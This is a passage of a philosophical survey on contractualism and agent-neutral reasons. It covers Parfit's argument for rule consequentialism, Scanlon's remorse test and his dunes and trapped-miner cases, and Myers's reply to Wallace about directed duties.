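The third step is the most surprising, because optimific principles will be very bad for some people. Parfit imagines a woman called Blue who would die young, along with the people she loves, if everyone accepted these principles. He has to show that even Blue has sufficient reason to choose them.

Parfit first considers a rich person who could give $10,000 to some of the poorest people in the world. He thinks that she has sufficient reason to do so, although some people would deny this. He then supposes that if she gave up the $10,000, the poorest would receive a thousand billion dollars. This could happen if a hundred million rich people voted on whether to pay a tax of $10,000 each, and her vote made the difference. She would then have sufficient reason to give up the money even if she gave a stranger's well-being only a millionth of the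 weight she gives her own.

Choosing principles for everyone, now and in the future, is a decision on this scale. Parfit assumes that the optimific principles would save several million people from dying young. Suppose Blue gives each stranger a millionth of the weight she gives herself, and gives half of her own weight to each of four people she loves. If she and all four die, her losses equal three lives like her own, and the optimific principles would have to save more than three million strangers to outweigh them. So if "several million" means four million, the argument works even for Blue, and hardly anyone cares as little about strangers as she does.

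Parfit's argument is weaker when less is at stake. Someone might change just one of the optimific principles, to protect a few people in a rare situation. Things would then go only slightly worse, and the huge numbers that persuaded Blue would be missing. Parfit sees the problem and says his argument could cover principles that are optimific or close to it. He doesn't think this matters much. But many disputes between contractualists and consequentialists are about rare cases, and if two sets of principles that differ only in such a case are both close enough to the best, the test may not settle which is right.

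In *The Kantian argument for consequentialism*, Otsuka (2009) disputes Parfit's claim that people would lack decisive reasons to choose principles that prohibit harming others. Parfit can reply that anyone who rejects a principle because it permits harm is relying on the belief that harming people is wrong, which the test excludes. But the way he sets up the test also matters. Maria's reason not to kill is a reason against an act, and nobody in the thought experiment decides whether to kill someone. Each person decides which principles the whole world will live by, which makes it natural to compare outcomes. So the test readily counts neutral reasons to promote something, but it has no obvious place for a reason that, though neutral in form, is only a reason not to do something.

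Portmore (2015), in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, argues that people don't always have sufficient reason to act as rule consequentialism requires. This objection could be right even if Parfit is right about Blue. She may have sufficient reason to choose principles that will save millions, but when she has to act on one of them, she may save only a few people and lose everything herself.

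Parfit claims only that Blue *could* rationally choose the optimific principles. He allows that she might also rationally choose principles that are better for herself. But Scanlon's test is about what people could reasonably refuse, and Blue might reasonably refuse a sacrifice that she could rationally accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit connects the two by arguing that if there is only one principle everyone could rationally choose, no one's objection to it could be as strong as the strongest objection to each alternative. Rule consequentialism, Kantian contractualism and Scanlon's contractualism would then agree about which acts are wrong. Parfit calls the combination the Triple Theory. But as Hooker points out, it requires Scanlon's theory to allow people to add up benefits.

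### Justification to each person

Scanlon's theory and rule consequentialism don't conflict over Jones, if the best rules tell us to rescue him from his electric shocks. They conflict when the best rules favour many people with small losses over one person with a large one. Case One may be an example if the number of people is enormous. Under those rules, Jack would die at 30 and everyone else would live to 75 instead of 70. If people can reject a principle because of its impersonal effects, then, since saving Jack would make the outcome worse, the others can reject a principle that saves him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the single person's complaint is as strong as before in such a case, but that other people can now defeat it. It suggests that those who like contractualism for its non-utilitarian verdicts will think this gives up the core of the theory.

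On Scanlon's contractualist view, we should be able to tell Jack that we took his reasons as seriously as anyone else's in choosing our principle. If we tell him instead that the outcome is better, we have counted his loss only as part of an overall result.

Parfit could answer that we are still offering Jack a reason of his own, since he too has reason to want other people to live longer. In discussing Mill, Scanlon distinguishes two senses of a person's good. The narrow sense includes only what benefits her, while the broad sense includes everything she has reason to want, such as an end to a famine in a distant country. In the broad sense, the better outcome is part of Jack's good, and we can justify our choice to him by pointing to it. But we would give the same justification to a bystander who lost nothing, so it doesn't respond to anything about Jack's position.

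On Scanlon's revised theory, if losing five years is serious enough to be relevant to losing 40 years, each of the others also has a claim, and enough of these claims might outweigh Jack's. But even then, we could name people who would have had a complaint if we had saved him.

On Parfit's view, a better outcome could defeat someone's objection even if no one on the other side had a complaint. Suppose the better energy policy would ruin the health of a miner alive today. If we chose the selfish policy instead, people in 2150 would have worse lives, but none of them would be worse off than they would otherwise have been. For Parfit, the badness of that future might still defeat the miner's objection. Limiting impersonal grounds to special cases doesn't protect her, because hers is one of them. Parfit can say that she has reason to care how people will live in 2150. This would be a good answer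 if the better policy merely raised her electricity bill. But if it ruined her health, she could reply that we are sacrificing her to an improvement that nobody would have been entitled to demand.

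## Agent-neutral reasons as an influence on the strength of personal objections

On a middle position between Scanlon's original theory and Parfit's revision, people may object to a principle only for personal reasons, but agent-neutral reasons can affect whether their objections succeed. Scanlon explores this position in *Contractualism and Justification*, an essay in Stepanians and Frauchiger's *Reason, Justification, and Contractualism* (2021). For example, nobody can reject a principle by citing the value of a canyon, but if a landowner objects to a principle that protects the canyon, the canyon's value might make his objection too weak to justify rejecting the principle.

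### Grounds for objecting and what can defeat them

Scanlon excluded impersonal reasons partly because of what he calls the *remorse test*, which holds that the appropriate way to feel bad about an act shows what kind of wrong it was. When he read Peter Singer's argument for famine relief, he was troubled that starving people had reasons to want his help and he was not responding to them. Someone who helps fill the Grand Canyon with trash should also feel bad, but about the canyon. Scanlon concluded that an act is wrong in his sense only if somebody has a sufficient personal reason to reject any principle that permits it.

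He inferred the one-against-one rule from this, but in 2021 he calls that inference too quick. The remorse test shows what an objection must start from, but not what can defeat it. He first uses this point to let numbers count, through the reasons of everyone affected, and then asks whether impersonal reasons could play a similar role.

Saying that neutral reasons affect the *strength* of an objection is slightly imprecise, because Scanlon no longer thinks that reasons have a strength of their own that we could measure before deciding between them. On his view, one reason is stronger than another only in the sense that it is sufficient when the two conflict, or would be in similar circumstances. If a principle that protects a forest would make a man lose his farm, his loss is the same however valuable the forest is. But the forest's value may affect whether that loss is a sufficient reason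 to reject the principle.

Objections are harder to compare if agent-neutral reasons affect their strength. On the simpler view, we could imagine one person facing both burdens and ask which she would have reason to avoid. If it would be sensible for her to accept a week of pain to save her leg, then a person who would lose a leg has a stronger objection than a person who would be in pain for a week. Scanlon doesn't endorse this test, but he sees its appeal because it doesn't seem to rely on moral judgements. However, it can't take account of how many people would die or of the value of a forest. Scanlon admits that if we judge directly whether a reason is sufficient, the theory explains less and gives less clear guidance.

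He also gives a case in which the middle position fails. Many people take a short cut over the dunes behind a beach, which erodes them and destroys the habitat of plants and birds. Going round would be mildly inconvenient. Suppose that the erosion makes no difference to any person's life, and compare two principles:

- **Walking on the dunes is forbidden.** The walkers have a small personal objection, and the value of the dunes may make it insufficient. If so, nobody can reasonably reject this principle.
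- **Walking on the dunes is permitted.** Nobody has a personal objection to this, and the value of the dunes can't be a ground for rejecting it. So nobody can reasonably reject this principle either.

The second principle survives, so walking on the dunes is not wrong in the contractualist sense. Scanlon accepts this. He thinks what is wrong with the walking is the damage to the dunes itself, not any failure to justify the walking to other people.

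The middle position is therefore much weaker than Parfit's proposal, because it allows neutral reasons to remove an objection but not to supply one. It can't be used to show that the selfish energy policy is wrong, since nobody has a personal objection to that policy, any more than it can be used to show that walking on the dunes is wrong. But the badness of the future can still count against the objection of the miner whose health the better policy would ruin.

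### One trapped miner and many small risks

The middle position looks more promising in a case Scanlon discusses from Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). A mining company can spend its money either on rescuing a trapped miner, who will otherwise die, or on safety measures that would cut every other miner's risk of dying in the same way from 3% to 1%. The measures would save one life on average if there are 50 other miners and about 20 if there are 1,000, though nobody can say whose.

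Frick argues that we should assess the benefits of safety *ex ante*, meaning before anyone knows who will be unlucky. Scanlon took a different view in 1998 but now finds Frick's argument convincing. On this view, each miner has reason to want the safety measures because they would lower her risk by two percentage points. The trapped miner has a far stronger reason to want help, since he will certainly die without it. If we compare people one against one, his reason prevails whether there are 50 others or 1,000.

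This seems right when there are 50 others. But with 1,000, saving him means that about 20 people will die later, which Frick points out is difficult to accept. Those deaths don't change anybody's personal reason, because each miner's risk is the same as before. Scanlon infers that if the deaths count in favour of the safety measures, they must count impersonally. According to Scanlon, Frick concludes that if failing to prevent the deaths would wrong people, the best explanation is that interpersonal morality has two parts, one responding to the reasons individuals have and the other to the impersonal value of their lives.

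Scanlon suggests an alternative that keeps a single test:

1. The trapped miner objects to a principle that requires the company to spend the money on safety, because he would die.
2. The value of the 20 lives makes it unreasonable for him to insist on being saved.
3. Each of the other miners has a personal reason, though a small one, to object to a principle that requires the company to rescue him.
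4. Since his objection is insufficient, their small reasons may be sufficient, so they can reject that principle.

The third step makes this case different from the dunes, where nobody had a personal reason that supported the same conclusion as the neutral one. Scanlon is tentative about the argument. "It is not obvious to me that this is so", he writes, and he isn't sure what the company ought to do. The argument also doesn't show that the company must invest in safety. Even if the other miners can reject a principle that *requires* the rescue, an acceptable principle may still permit it. The same reasoning might allow them to reject that principle too, but Scanlon doesn't say so.

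A more serious worry is that the personal reasons contribute so little. The other miners' reasons were much too weak to defeat the trapped miner's, and they succeed only because the neutral reason has already made his objection insufficient. Suppose we add to the dunes case a visitor who would slightly miss the birds. She has a small personal reason to object to the walking. If the value of the dunes has already made the walkers' objection insufficient, hers could succeed, and walking on the dunes would then wrong her. It would be odd if ruining the dunes wronged someone only when somebody happened to like the birds.

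Scanlon's later method of counting the reasons of everyone affected might make the agent-neutral reason unnecessary. In a note to his 2025 paper, Scanlon allows that several people's lesser reasons may together count as much as one person's greater reason when we assess the burdens of rejecting a principle. The trapped miner would then have to weigh his death against the small risks to 1,000 people.

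But we would need to know why these risks can add up to something comparable with a death when 1,000 headaches can't. The obvious answer is that about 20 people will die when so many face a risk of this size, but this brings back the deaths that were supposed to count only impersonally. A contractualist could reply that even a small risk of death is a serious matter for the person who faces it. That is plausible for two percentage points but less plausible for one in a million, though in a country of 100 million people a risk of that size would still lead to about 100 deaths.

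In the closing pages of the 2025 paper, Scanlon sums up his argument about numbers but neither repeats nor withdraws the suggestion that impersonal reasons can make a personal objection insufficient, which leaves the question open.

### Wallace's question about who is wronged

Jay Wallace argues in *The Moral Nexus* (2019) that morality is at its core a network of directed duties. Someone who breaks such a duty wrongs a particular person by failing to give her concerns equal and appropriate respect, and she can resent this in a way that third parties can't. Scanlon had presented versions of his essay since 2016, and Wallace considers a proposal of this kind. He worries that letting agent-neutral reasons affect the strength of personal objections would weaken the connection between a duty and the people we owe it to.

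Robert H. Myers sets out Wallace's worry and tries to answer it in *Agent-Neutral Reasons and Contractualist Moral Theory*, a paper in a special issue of the Royal Institute of Philosophy's journal in honour of Samuel Scheffler. The worry arises even if neutral reasons only break ties. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person or five. All six have the same personal reason to want to live, and the value of the additional lives makes it her duty to save the five, but she saves the one.

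The five have lost something that no bystander has lost, but the one would have lost it too if the rescuer had saved the five. To show that she *wronged* the five, we have to show that she gave their concerns less respect than they deserved. This is hard to do, because the person she saved had a concern just as important as any of theirs. If she ignored anything, it was the value of the additional lives, and that value gave everyone a reason to save them.

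If neutral reasons can make personal objections insufficient, the suffering of the stray dog on Bob's rock might defeat Alan's objection but not Bob's. A rescuer who went to Alan's rock would then wrong Bob. But overlooking the dog is hardly a failure to respect *Bob's* concerns.

Frick's case is harder still. In the tie, the five people's concerns were at least as important as the one's, but each of the other miners has much less at stake than the trapped man. If the company rescues him, it is hard to see how it has denied their concerns equal respect. Scanlon's 2025 argument about numbers doesn't settle this, because it applies only to people with equally strong reasons.

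### Myers's four kinds of reason

Myers uses "agent-neutral" more narrowly than Ridge does. He applies it only to reasons that come from a goal everyone should promote, which are neutral as a goal in the sense explained earlier. Following Korsgaard, he treats reasons that come from the way we ought to treat people separately. This gives him four kinds of reason, and any of them could be a reason to help a friend who is in pain after an accident:

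| | **Holds whoever she is** | **Depends on her being a friend** |
|---|---|---|
| **From a goal** | *Agent-neutral:* everyone should promote the goal that nobody is in pain | *Agent-relative:* everyone should promote the goal that their own friends are not in pain |
| **From a way of treating people** | *Relation-neutral:* everyone should treat any person as having some claim on their help | *Relation-relative:* everyone should treat their friends as having some claim on their help |

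The reason against violent assault, for example, is relation-neutral. It is neutral in form but is not a reason to reduce the number of assaults. Myers is therefore not asking about reasons of this kind when he asks whether contractualism can use agent-neutral reasons. His term for Parfit's impersonalist restriction is the "individualist restriction".

Myers assumes that there are facts about reasons that don't depend on our practices or attitudes. He thinks such facts could support reasons of all four kinds, and he makes two claims about how the kinds are related.

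Agent-neutral reasons are probably more basic than the other kinds. They are simpler, and he thinks they help to explain why there are reasons of the other kinds, and not the other way around. If I have a special reason to promote a friend's well-being, it is because there was already a neutral reason to promote it, and our shared history made it matter more for me. The reasons that come from ways of treating people arise because a person is an agent with reasons of her own, and merely promoting her well-being doesn't take enough account of this.

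Myers also claims that the less basic reasons are often much stronger. A person's history and circumstances help make her the particular person she is, so it isn't surprising that reasons connected with them matter greatly to her. Treating people in the right way often matters more than promoting their well-being, because it respects them as particular people. Myers therefore asks consequentialists to accept that neutral reasons are often weak, and contractualists to accept that these reasons should still have a central role.

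His account of friendship is attractive, and it resembles Löschke's view that a father's relationship with his daughter strengthens a reason that everyone has to save her. But other relative reasons fit it less well. If I promise to phone at noon, there may be no existing reason to phone then instead of at one o'clock for the promise to strengthen. Personal projects raise a similar problem. In *Accounting for the Normative Force of Project-Dependent Reasons* (2025), Monika Betzler argues that projects such as writing a novel are irreducible sources of reasons for the people who pursue them. If she is right, a novelist's reason to finish her book is not just a stronger version of a reason everyone already had.

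Myers could say that neutral reasons play an indirect role. Perhaps promises bind us because everyone benefits from being able to rely on them. But that would be a different kind of explanation, in which the neutral reason supports the practice of promising as a whole, and the practice gives rise to the reason to keep a particular promise.

### Whether ignoring neutral reasons is a failure of respect

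Myers uses the claim about basicness to answer Wallace. He argues that if people's personal concerns depend on neutral reasons, we may sometimes fail to respect those concerns by ignoring the neutral reasons they arose from. In Frick's case, the other miners' concerns about their own safety arose from everyone's reason to minimise the loss of human life. If the company rescues the trapped man and this leads to a great many later deaths, it fails to take proper account of that reason, and so fails to respect the other miners' concerns. They can resent this in a way that a bystander could not.

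He limits the claim in two ways. He holds that the company doesn't wrong the other miners if rescuing the man leads to only slightly more than one expected death among them, and he denies that many minor burdens can together outweigh a certain death.

This improves on the simple version of the middle position because it specifies which neutral reasons can affect an objection. Bob's concern to stay alive didn't arise from a reason to spare dogs pain, so the rescuer who ignores the dog shows Bob no disrespect. But Inés's wish to protect the canyon does depend on a neutral reason. Someone who weighed it as though it were a private hobby would misunderstand the wish, and it would be natural for her to feel that he hadn't taken her seriously.

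It is less clear that a person's concern with her own survival works in the same way. Perhaps everyone has reason to save her partly because she has so much reason to want to live, in which case the neutral reason would depend on the personal one. Scanlon's 2021 essay contrasts two views. The first is that human beings are valuable, so it matters what happens to them. The second, which Scanlon favours, is that human beings are special because they have reasons themselves, including reasons to object to how others treat them. Myers needs something like the first view, which a contractualist has no obvious need to accept.

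Even if a concern did arise from an agent-neutral reason, respecting the concern might not require attention to that reason. Suppose promises bind us because the practice of promising benefits everyone. A man who keeps his promise to me without thinking about the practice hasn't slighted my claim. But if he breaks it because he has worked out that this will strengthen the practice, he wrongs me even though he has attended to the source of my claim.

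It is also unclear whether the other miners have a complaint of their own. If there are 50 of them, each facing a risk two percentage points higher than necessary, Myers's view gives a miner no complaint when the trapped man is rescued. If there are 1,000, she can resent the rescue, even though her own risk is the same and only the number of other people at risk has changed. Myers thinks she can complain that the company only compared her concern with the trapped man's and didn't count it together with the other miners' concerns. But this resembles Christine's complaint on the rock, which Scanlon no longer counts as a personal reason.

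If that complaint succeeds, it is hard to stop others from making it. Each viewer of the football match could say that his enjoyment matters partly because everyone has reason to promote people's well-being, and that we ignored this when we compared him only with Jones in the transmitter room. Myers denies that the viewers could win, but appealing to a concern's origin doesn't explain why the complaint fails for them and succeeds for the miners. He needs a separate account of which burdens are relevant to which, and Scanlon hasn't solved that problem either.

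Myers suggests that the miners' reactions would support him. At first they might accept that their small risks gave them no reasonable objection to the rescue, but on reflection they might come to resent it and think their resentment justified. Some people might well react this way. But the trapped man might equally resent dying to spare other people small risks, so we still have to decide which resentment is justified.

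### Why basicness remains unproved

Myers admits that he hasn't established that neutral reasons are more basic, and he raises the obvious challenge himself. If facts about human nature alone can explain why everyone has reason to promote human well-being, then facts about two people's history alone might explain why they have special reasons to help each other. There would then be several kinds of reason, each with its own explanation, and none would depend on the others.

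He answers that he takes normative properties to be causal properties, so he expects them to have some structure. He would find it remarkable if there were several kinds of reason and none was more basic than the rest. He grants that few philosophers share this conviction and that, even if it were right, the basic kind might not be agent-neutral. The friendship example doesn't settle this, because a critic can accept that everyone has reason to help an injured woman and still think that her friend has a separate reason that doesn't depend on the reason everyone has.

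Myers recommends the approach Scheffler takes in his work on future generations. Scheffler argues that people would not value their activities and traditions as they do if they didn't also value the survival of those activities and traditions long after their own deaths. A choir singer, for instance, might find rehearsals much less worthwhile if she learned that nobody would ever sing that music again. Myers takes this as strong evidence that people's reasons to pursue such activities depend on other reasons they are less aware of.

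But as he points out, those other reasons are not agent-neutral. The singer cares about the future of *her* tradition, and someone from another tradition needn't care about it. Scheffler also writes mainly about what people do value, not what they should value. Myers thinks that further investigation of the same kind may reveal underlying agent-neutral reasons, but he doesn't claim to have found them. For his reply to Wallace, he would have to find them beneath each miner's wish not to die, which is much simpler than a love of choral music.
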